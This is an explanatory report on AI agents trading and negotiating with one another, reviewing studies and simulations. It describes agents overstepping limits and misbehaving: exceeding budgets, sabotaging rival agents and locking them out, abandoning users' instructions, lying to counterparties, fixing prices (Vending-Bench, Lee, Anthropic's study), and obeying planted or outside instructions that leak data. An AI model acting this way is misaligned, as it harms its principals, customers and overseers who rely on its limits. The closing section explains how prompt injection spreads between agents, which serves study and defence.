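Price bands should prevent one-cent trades like Accenture's wherever they apply. They did not prevent the disruption of 24 August 2015, when many exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a company's) sold for far less than their holdings were worth. The new rules triggered more than 1,200 trading pauses that day. When trading in a company's shares pauses, any fund that owns them becomes harder to value, so safeguards for individual shares can interfere with each other.

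Some other failures were outages rather than sudden price moves. On 22 August 2013, trading on Nasdaq stopped for three hours after connection problems with another exchange, NYSE Arca, overloaded the system that distributes prices. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* notes that European markets had no comparable flash crash, but that at least one European exchange had an outage in most months of 2011. Currency markets also had flash crashes, involving the pound in October 2016 and the yen in January 2019. Currency trading is spread across many venues and dealers, with no common circuit breaker.

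Counting crashes before and after 2010 wouldn't show whether the safeguards helped. Gao and Mizrach found breakdowns in US shares in every year from 1993 to 2011, with a general decline apart from the financial crisis, so any later improvement might have continued that trend. The European testing duties are even harder to assess, because a crash that a test prevented leaves no record. There is reasonable evidence that exchanges can limit how far a crash goes, but little evidence that testing each program separately prevents one.

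### How far does the comparison with AI agents go?

The clearest parallel with AI agents is that a precaution can make sense for each company but do harm when many take it at once. Companies that deploy agents commonly want them to stop and ask a person when something looks wrong. If hundreds of purchasing agents paused after the same odd price or news report, a supplier could lose most of its orders within minutes, much as some shares lost their buyers in 2010.

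Language-model agents are much harder to predict than the booksellers' programs. Eisen worked out both pricing rules from a few public prices and could then forecast the next price almost to the dollar. No comparable formula exists for an agent that haggles in words. Reid and colleagues point out that language models can respond differently to small changes in wording and may not succeed consistently at a repeated task. A successful test with one counterparty is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in its next conversation than it would be for a program that follows a fixed rule.

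A language model's open-ended behaviour can also help, because the model may identify $2 million as an absurd price for a textbook even if nobody has programmed a maximum. The deployer can't count on this, but it can add a fixed limit in ordinary software outside the model, which the booksellers lacked. AP2's signed spending limits do this for buyers, but nothing like a 5% price band exists for a false promise about a bicycle's brakes. Price bands also do little against pricing programs that keep prices steadily too high, because those prices never jump suddenly.

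The larger difference is who controls the place where the programs meet. CME could stop all E-mini trading because every order passed through its system, and account records showed investigators who had traded. Amazon could have set a maximum price for its sellers. The share market was harder to control because it had many exchanges, but a regulator could order them all to pause together. On the open internet, nobody can pause every agent or cancel thousands of bad deals, and there may be no shared record of who took part. The financial safeguards are therefore much better suited to marketplaces with an operator and common rules than to agents that meet on ordinary websites.

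Agents that exchange written messages are also far slower than high-frequency traders, which in principle gives people more time to step in. But the booksellers' programs changed prices only about once a day, and the book's price still passed $1 million before anyone corrected it.

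## Who gains and who loses when agents bargain with each other?

An agent can cost its principal money in an ordinary sale, with no sudden jump in price for a monitor to catch. Suppose again that the shopper will pay at most $80 for the bicycle and the shop will accept no less than $55. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The $25 between the two limits is the *surplus*, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. If *b* is the buyer's ceiling, *s* the seller's floor and *p* the price, then

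buyer's gain = *b* − *p*, seller's gain = *p* − *s*, surplus = *b* − *s*.

At a price of $62, ignoring delivery costs, the shopper gains $18 and the shop gains $7, so she gets 72% of the surplus. At $78, she gains only $2, or 8%. The price could end up at $78 simply because the shop's agent asked for her budget and her own agent answered truthfully.

Nothing about the $78 sale looks wrong. The price is within her limit, so it would pass AP2's checks, and the receipt looks just like one for $62. To notice the loss, she would have to know the shop's lowest acceptable price or what a better agent would have achieved. AP2's checks would, however, reject a sale at $85, because it exceeds her limit.

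When agents bargain only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss, but negotiating other terms can increase the total gain. If delivery costs the shop $5 and is worth $15 to the shopper, including it adds $10 for the two to share. If their agents never discuss delivery, the shop and the shopper miss out on that $10.

### Do weaker agents get worse deals?

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran a market four times in which AI agents traded on behalf of its employees. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in the market was $12.

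The participants did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run when they ranked the results without knowing which model was which. Chance could easily produce that split, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest preference. These participants could also compare several outcomes, whereas an ordinary shopper sees only one.

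All the models in Project Deal came from one developer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) paired nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Qwen models). Each model bargained as buyer and as seller with every model, including itself, over 50 products ranging from electronics to houses. Both sides had the retail price. The buyer also had its own budget, and the seller had an estimated wholesale cost. With five budget levels, the design comes to 9 × 9 × 50 × 5 = 20,250 negotiations.

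The researchers measured the cost of using a weak agent against a baseline in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. When OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the average price was 14% lower. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, it paid 2% more. The 14% is a drop in price, not in earnings as the study describes it, so the seller's profit falls by a larger percentage. For the bicycle shop, a drop from $70 to $60 would cut its profit from $15 to $5. The percentages come from only 39 cases with an average price of about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect house sales and may not apply to bicycles.

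OpenAI's o3 bargained hardest, winning the largest discounts as a buyer and conceding the least as a seller, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit among the sellers, about 13 times that of GPT-3.5. The agents did not bargain on behalf of real people, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have noticed these differences.

### When do agents break their principals' limits?

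Zhu, Sun and colleagues told buyer agents to reject any deal above budget and seller agents to reject any deal below cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, still went over budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. o3 exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini (2.7% of cases against 0.4%), even though o3 was the better negotiator.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price. In the transcripts the researchers examined, this often began when the seller asked about the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and the seller raised its offer towards that figure. Buyers with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with a low budget can only close a deal at a low price.

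Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied 9,840 contract negotiations between a supplier and a retailer. They tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, models in the weakest tier accepted a loss-making contract, which their instructions forbade, in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the flagships in none. In most of these cases, the retailer had overestimated its expected revenue.

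Nearly all the failures came from two older models that do not reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini accepted a loss-making contract in 36% of its negotiations, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same tier, did so in 2.9%. The danger has therefore probably shrunk for deployers using current leading models, but it remains for those that choose a small, cheap one.

### Why does the first offer usually win?

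A shopper's agent can also lose by not shopping around. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and one at Arizona State University, studies this in a simulated market. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers search among 300 businesses, ask about prices and services, receive proposals and pay. A typical request is for a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

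The customer benefits only if the purchase meets every requirement. If *V* is the value of a complete match, *F* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price, the customer's gain is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*.

The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. A customer who pays the normal price of $20 for a meal therefore gains $20 if everything matches and loses $20 if the live music is missing.

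Agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never the third. According to the researchers, answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. An agent that pays at once loses nothing if all the offers are equal, but it cannot find out whether a better one was on its way. A bicycle shop that instantly offers $78 would beat one that takes a minute to offer $60, so shops would have more reason to speed up their replies than to cut their prices.

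When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened because agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals.

Businesses could also manipulate some buyers with invented awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. False credentials and popularity claims drew extra payments from two small models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Prompt injection, in the form of instructions planted in a business's description, often diverted every payment by those two models and by GPT-4o.

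The market had no human customers to notice a loss. It also seems to have used one model at a time for both customers and businesses, so it compared models without pairing different developers' agents. The first-offer bias appeared in every model, so it looks like a weakness of each model on its own, which its developer could have found without a rival's agent.

### Does the result depend on the pairing?

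Testing models against each other is informative only if it reveals something that separate tests miss. Liang and Xu provide the best evidence, because they paired flagship models from three developers in both roles of a negotiation game. In the game, a retailer buys from a supplier, and the two negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the supplier $30 and sells to consumers for $60, and only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. The table shows the retailer's average share of the surplus, with each figure based on 240 negotiations.

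| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

A developer that tests its model only against copies of itself can't separate the model's skill as a buyer from its skill as a seller. Alibaba would see that Qwen3-Max captures 91.4% of the surplus when it buys from itself, but could not tell whether the model is a good buyer or a poor seller. Its results against other developers' models show that it is a good buyer and a very poor seller. It kept only 34% of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5.2 and 21% when it sold to Gemini. As a seller, it also accepted three loss-making contracts in these mixed pairings, but none against itself.

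Qwen always did better than Gemini as a buyer when both faced the same seller. Liang and Xu rank Gemini as the strongest buyer because it averaged 66.7% against the other two flagships, but that average includes bargaining against Qwen, the weakest seller. Qwen's average does not, because a mixed pairing cannot match a model with itself.

They also conclude that bargaining power is "relational, not intrinsic". The table supports a weaker claim. Suppose each model has one fixed score as a buyer and another as a seller, and the buyer's share is

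share ≈ 60.7 + *B* + *S*,

where 60.7 is the average of the table, *B* is −11.6 for GPT-5.2, +1.7 for Gemini and +9.9 for Qwen, and *S* is −10.3, −8.0 and +18.2 for the same models as sellers. For Gemini buying from Qwen, this gives 80.6, against an actual 79.0. All nine figures come out within three points. The counterparty matters a great deal, but mostly through its general strength in its role, and little is left over for a special effect of any one pairing.

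If this holds more widely, a developer could use both agents' results against a few common opponents to predict much of how its agent will fare against a rival. The evidence so far comes from three models in one simple game, with results averaged over many settings. It doesn't cover rarer failures, such as two agents interpreting "authorised" differently, because an average share would hide them.

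A larger tournament assumes this kind of regularity from the start. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested 13 models from several developers on cases from business school negotiation courses. Leaving aside adjustments for who speaks first and for each case's roles, their ranking gives model *i* a single skill *θᵢ* and predicts its share against model *j* as

1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)).

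The formula predicts that a model with a skill lead of 0.5 will get 62% of the surplus. It gives each model a single skill value and has no term for particular pairs, so readers cannot tell from the ranking whether a model buys well but sells badly.

*PieArena* also shows that tests pairing a model with a copy of itself can measure how much of the possible joint surplus the two achieve. In a negotiation over a job offer, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, compared with 87% for pairs of business students and 80% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus reached 90% with extra software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. A deployer can add such software without retraining the model.

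Deployers also influence the outcome through their instructions. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side lost by waiting. A patience of 0.9 meant that each further round reduced the value of a deal by 10%, and a patience of 0.4 meant a reduction of 60%. Patient buyers facing impatient sellers got 71% of the surplus, while impatient buyers facing patient sellers got 40%. Economic theory predicts a wider gap, with 91% for the patient buyers and 13% for the impatient ones. In tests between copies of the same model, Liang and Xu could explain only 15% of the variation, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part.

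The evidence on whether an agent's tone affects its results is mixed. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini. Over about 120,000 negotiations, warm agents closed more deals but got less from each, and dominant agents got more. In Project Deal, instructions to haggle aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. The competitors had several rounds to refine their instructions, whereas the participants in Project Deal, who were Anthropic employees, gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes.

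### Is unequal bargaining anything new?

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents lose predictably, but it leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequality. People have always bargained on unequal terms. A car dealer negotiates every day, while most customers do so only once in several years, and few would call that a safety problem. Agents could even narrow the gap, because someone who hates haggling and would have paid full price gains from even a mediocre agent.

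Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, reply that agents differ from earlier tools because one person can direct many of them at once and because they compete with each other directly at machine speed. A skilled salesperson can haggle with only a few customers at a time, but a shop's agent could haggle with thousands. Delegation may also widen the differences between people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for negotiating agents than when people negotiated with each other.

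Shared weaknesses are a stronger reason for concern. Customers who haggle badly do so in different ways, so a dealer has to figure out each one separately. If a million shoppers use the same model, a seller can buy access to it and practise until it finds an approach that works on all of them. An extra $2.45 per purchase is too little for a shopper to notice, but it adds up to $2.45 million over a million purchases. None of these experiments measured exploitation on that scale among real users, so the risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

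A shared weakness is also easier to repair, because one update can protect every user. But it is hard to find when no individual user sees a loss. A developer or marketplace that can compare prices across many users is much better placed to find it than the users are.

### What could a developer fix alone?

Broken limits are the easiest failure to fix, because a developer can use ordinary software to give its agent the kind of fixed limit that the booksellers lacked. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), which runs a tournament of nine open language models against rule-based and other negotiators, uses this method to ensure that every offer is legal. A price check doesn't cover a contract whose value depends on uncertain demand, but software can calculate the expected profit and reject the contract if the result is negative.

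A developer can also train its agent to wait for several offers, keep its budget private and distrust unsupported claims. The developer can play the pushy seller in these tests itself. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) finds that leading general-purpose models lack the discipline needed to sell well, and proposes reinforcement learning on negotiations whose outcomes a program can verify. A developer needs outside opponents to discover that its model sells badly, as Qwen3-Max does, but black-box access to those opponents is enough.

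No developer can guarantee its users a good share of the surplus from a deal, because that depends on the other agent too. If two developers improve their agents equally, a negotiation over price alone may end at the same price as before. Training selling agents to hold out for more could also make it easier for them to keep prices high together, which would hurt every buyer.

A developer also cannot stop its agent's counterparties from lying. *PieArena* scored Gemini 3 Pro as lying in about 40% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 32%, with much lower rates for xAI's models. A developer could train its own agent to stop inventing rival buyers, but if such lies raise prices, its customers would be at a disadvantage when selling until other developers did the same.

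## Do agents in a shared market collude, clash or fail together?

In experiments, agents have colluded, clashed and failed together, although much of the evidence comes from groups in which every agent ran on the same developer's models. Mixing models from different developers makes some shared failures rarer, but it does not reliably stop agents from keeping prices high, because that depends on which models take part.

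### How can sellers collude without talking?

*Tacit collusion* means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between them. Suppose two shops each pay $50 for the same bicycle, and ten customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices match. Each shop can charge $80 or $70. The table shows daily profits, with shop A's first.

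| | B charges $80 | B charges $70 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $80 | $150, $150 | $0, $200 |
| A charges $70 | $200, $0 | $100, $100 |

On any single day, A does better at $70 whatever B does, and the same goes for B, so both charge $70 and earn $100. This changes if the shops meet every day and see each other's prices. A shop that cuts its price earns an extra $50 today, but if the other shop then charges $70 for good, the first shop loses $50 on every later day. Let *C* be a shop's daily profit when both keep the high price, *D* its profit when it cuts alone, *N* its profit when both charge $70, and *δ* the weight it gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the high price pays if

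*C* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *D* + *δN* / (1 − *δ*), which means *δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*) = 50 / 100 = 0.5.

With four shops sharing the same customers, *C* falls to $75 and *N* to $50, and the threshold rises to 0.83. Collusion should therefore be harder when there are more sellers or when sellers are impatient.

Simple pricing programs can learn to collude. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let copies of one program set prices against each other in a simulated market, as Lee recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). The program used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much profit each price will bring. Prices settled above the competitive level, and the programs learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Other researchers dispute how much of this is coordination, because a program that stops trying new prices too early can also get stuck at a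 high one.

Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, they found that profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A trial of the software at a single station would have missed the effect.

Fish and colleagues (2024) then put GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market and simply told them to maximise long-run profit. Every seller again used the same model. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and their written plans mentioned avoiding price wars. Harmless-looking changes to the instructions affected how high prices went.

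### What happened when many copies of Claude met?

Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems included a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

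 A ban on messages would therefore not have kept prices competitive.

The agents also made the same choices when nobody asked them to. In an early version of a project to build a computer game, 30 agents started at once, and 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

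Duplicate branch names are only a nuisance, but agents behaving alike did more damage when they shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Asking more often makes sense for an individual agent, much as pausing made sense for an individual trading firm in the Flash Crash.

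Agents clashed when their instructions conflicted. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one shared codebase, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised their own programs and locked each other out. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour episodes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

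A truce between agents can still leave a user worse off. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its language. The Mythos models often locked other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

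Groups also made poor use of what their members knew. In one test, four agents chose between two options, and the facts they all shared favoured the wrong one. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, which pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly close to 100% of the time, compared with about 85% for groups of Mythos 5 agents and 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. Committees of people make the same mistake when they mainly discuss what everyone already knows.

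Cooperation went better when the work was easy to divide. A group of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview, with a shared forum, found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. The group processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the code that both methods covered, the cost per flaw was similar. When agents built a game, they had to work on each other's code, and the older models' changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files.

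Because all these agents were Claude models, Anthropic could find all of these failures without a rival's help and can try to train them away. The study is strong evidence that testing one agent at a time is not enough, but it provides little evidence about groups of agents from different developers.

### Do sellers with different models charge less?

Lee tested mixed markets with small, cheap models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. In each of 200 rounds, four sellers set their prices at the same time, without exchanging messages. They saw recent prices and their own sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. Each unit cost the seller 1. The competitive price was 1.33, and the sellers' joint profit would be highest at the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the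 other three stayed at 2.05 would raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round and reduce each rival's to 0.08.

Lee measures collusion by how much of the possible extra profit the sellers obtain:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ₙ) / (*π*ₘ − *π*ₙ),

where *π* is their average profit, *π*ₙ the profit at the competitive price and *π*ₘ the profit at the monopoly price. Competitive pricing gives 0% and perfect collusion 100%. The score also falls, and can turn negative, when prices rise so far above the monopoly level that customers stop buying, so a low score doesn't always mean low prices. The table covers the last 50 rounds of 20 runs per market.

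| Sellers | Extra profit (Δ) | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
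| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixed markets obtained an average of 31% of the extra profit and same-model markets 40%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gemini and Claude obtained more of it together than either did in same-model markets, while the market with one of each model obtained almost none. Lee calls that last market significantly less collusive than the average same-model market, but after correction for the number of comparisons, none of the seven mixed markets differs significantly from its models' same-model results.

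Prices show a more consistent pattern, with the average price in all seven mixed markets lower than the average for the same models in separate markets. The difference was tiny for Gemini and Claude (2.08 against 2.10) but large for the market with one of each model (1.41 against 2.08). Much of the drop comes from GPT, whose prices drifted to around 3 in most runs when it competed only against itself. This suggests that buyers gained more from mixing than the profit scores imply, although the comparison is not a statistical test.

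The sellers behaved somewhat differently from the two bicycle shops. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both models adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then largely stopped. After that, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. High prices therefore lasted with little threat of punishment. This looks more like programs getting stuck than like a disciplined cartel, though buyers pay the same high price in either case.

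In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices up, and its rivals charged a few cents less and took more customers. A shop choosing a model for such a market would do best with DeepSeek. If every shop chose it, the result would be the all-DeepSeek market, where sellers obtained only 24% of the extra profit.

In this experiment, tests with copies of a single model poorly predicted the results when different models shared a market. The four same-model markets scored 40% on average, but the market with one of each model scored 2%. In Liang and Xu's bargaining experiment, by contrast, a model's general strength as a buyer or seller explained most of what happened in each pairing.

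Deployers' choices also affect how much agents collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran most of their experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one seller cared only about short-term profit, and to 7% when one could see less of its competitor's past prices. Both results fit the payoff calculation, since an impatient seller gains more from cutting its price and a seller with limited price data cannot reliably detect a competitor's cut. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

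Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also found that some configurations produced prices near the monopoly level, while others produced competitive prices. A developer that tests its model in one configuration therefore learns little about how the model will set prices in another.

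Lee also summarises an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) with pairs of OpenAI, xAI and Google models. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the agents not to collude did not.

### What did rival models do in Vending-Bench Arena?

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, models from different developers run competing vending machines at the same location for a year. They can write to one another, so they can collude explicitly. In one contest, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 exchanged emails under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

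According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which is the temptation in the payoff table. Customers saved only a cent a bottle compared with the agreed minimum.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. At one point Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar deals. It refunded customers $8.54 over six games, whereas Sol refunded $655 and still won. Agents in the simulation could report problems to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened, so the results may overstate how badly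 agents would behave under real supervision.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in four games between those three models. The earlier Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. The two Claude models faced different rivals, which could explain part of the change, but the rejections suggest that Opus 5.5 itself was less willing to collude. It also made less money than GPT-6 Sol, with an average balance of $8,094 compared with $10,530.

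Training seems to strongly affect these results. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed Claude's cartels and other misconduct in the Arena to business-specific training and training meant to help it resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) still found some price cartels, though fewer than with earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

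A developer can therefore do a lot to prevent explicit cartels by retraining its own model, but training an agent to refuse illegal deals doesn't necessarily stop it from matching a competitor's posted price.

### Does variety prevent shared failures?

A mix of models should make it less likely that many agents fail at once, but how much it helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two shops' agents each mishandle 1% of unusual orders. If *p* is that error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both mishandle the same order is

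*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two developers' models each fail on one order in 100, both fail on the same order one time in 10,000 when their errors are independent, about one in 200 when the correlation is 0.5, and one in 100 when their errors are perfectly correlated. The models could therefore differ in many ways and still provide little protection against failing together.

The pricing experiments offer indirect evidence about how correlated the models' errors are. In Lee's markets, Gemini sellers opened at the same price in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers also opened at a single price in all 220 of theirs. The two prices differed, but both were well above the monopoly level. DeepSeek opened that high 93% of the time, and GPT 45%. Models from different developers thus tended to err in the same direction, but less uniformly than copies of the same model did.

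Some of these errors were less common in mixed markets. With four GPT sellers, prices ended up far above the monopoly level in 14 of 20 runs. This fell to eight runs when two of the sellers were Gemini, two runs when they were DeepSeek, and none when they were Claude. It also never happened in the market with one seller of each model. GPT's instability was more persistent, and no market with a GPT seller reached stable prices in more than five of 20 runs.

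Mixing models from different developers doesn't protect against a weakness that they all share. Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested was biased towards the first offer, and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' tests. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family, but this would help only with errors that the two families don't share.

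Variety among agents may make it harder for them to coordinate, because their habits differ. That is welcome when sellers would otherwise fix prices, but harmful when agents need to share a queue or settle a dispute. Lee's results give limited support to this worry. Most of the price instability came from one model, GPT. When GPT is excluded, prices became stable in 50 of 60 runs with two developers' models and in 52 of 60 with one developer's, so mixing developers added little instability.

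The evidence therefore modestly favours using a variety of models to protect against shared failure. It is weaker on whether variety makes useful coordination harder, since keeping prices stable is much simpler than agreeing a truce over a codebase. Repeating Anthropic's codebase experiment with models from three developers would test this more directly, because each agent would have to interpret peace offers from models its own developer had not trained.

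## How do errors and malicious instructions pass from one company's agents to another's?

An error can pass between companies when their agents use the same word with different meanings. Agents can also spread a malicious instruction across companies by reading planted text, obeying it and repeating it to other agents. In some experiments such text has spread through many agents in a row, but simple defences have mostly stopped it. Researchers who looked for self-sustaining spread on a real site did not find a clear case.

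### One word, two meanings

Suppose a bicycle shop plans a sale for the weekend of 15 and 16 May. Its purchasing agent orders 40 bicycles from a wholesaler's agent and sets the field "deadline" to Friday 14 May, meaning that the bicycles must reach the shop by then. The wholesaler's agent takes it to mean the day the bicycles must leave the warehouse, so the wholesaler ships them on Friday and they arrive the following Wednesday.

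The shop had expected to sell the 40 items at $80 each, for a profit of 40 × $30 = $1,200. It now has to clear them at $45 each, for a loss of 40 × $5 = $200, so the misunderstanding costs it $1,400. Both companies' records are accurate, even though the wholesaler's show that the order shipped on time and the shop's show that it arrived five days late.

The error also gets harder to spot as it passes from one agent to the next. When the wholesaler's agent books a carrier, it sends a collection date and leaves out the word "deadline". The carrier's agent receives a clear instruction and has no reason to question it.

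A shared message format doesn't prevent this kind of misunderstanding. It specifies which fields a message contains and what type of value goes in each, so software can check that "deadline" holds a future date. 14 May passes that check whether it means the shipping date or the arrival date. Separate fields for "ship by" and "arrive by" would have prevented the mistake in this order, but somebody would have had to foresee the ambiguity, and "arrive by" still doesn't specify whether a delivery after closing time counts. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that companies also agree on what their key terms mean, which they could do in a contract.

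Agents from different companies can differ on whether "authorised" means authorised now or authorised when last checked. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer allows its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The seller's agent treats the purchase as currently authorised, but the buyer's agent last confirmed its permission a few days ago.

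Both agents could restate the terms before they commit, but this works only if they spell out the consequences. If both just repeat "deadline: 14 May", they will not notice that they mean different things by it, whereas "the bicycles will leave our warehouse on 14 May" would expose the problem. A cooling-off period would also give people time to notice the mistake. Reid and colleagues give no figures for how often such misunderstandings cost companies money. They note that OWASP, a software security organisation, lists differences in meaning among the weaknesses that a hostile agent could exploit.

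### How does planted text spread?

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the web page or message it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text that the agent treats as an instruction. Agents can also be too willing to obey outsiders who ask openly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, disclosed 124 email records and refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious.

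Planted text spreads only if it also causes the agent to pass it on in a message, document or post. If the agent saves the text in notes it rereads later, the text can outlast the conversation. If the text spreads from agent to agent, an attacker may need to reach only one that deals with the public. For example, a shop's customer-service agent could pass the text to the shop's purchasing agent, which could pass it to the wholesaler's agent.

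Whether the text keeps spreading depends on two numbers. If an infected agent meets *k* others and infects each with probability *p*, it produces on average

*R* = *kp*

new infections. The spread grows while *R* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. With three contacts and a 50% chance of infection, *R* is 1.5. With three contacts and a 10% chance, it is 0.3.

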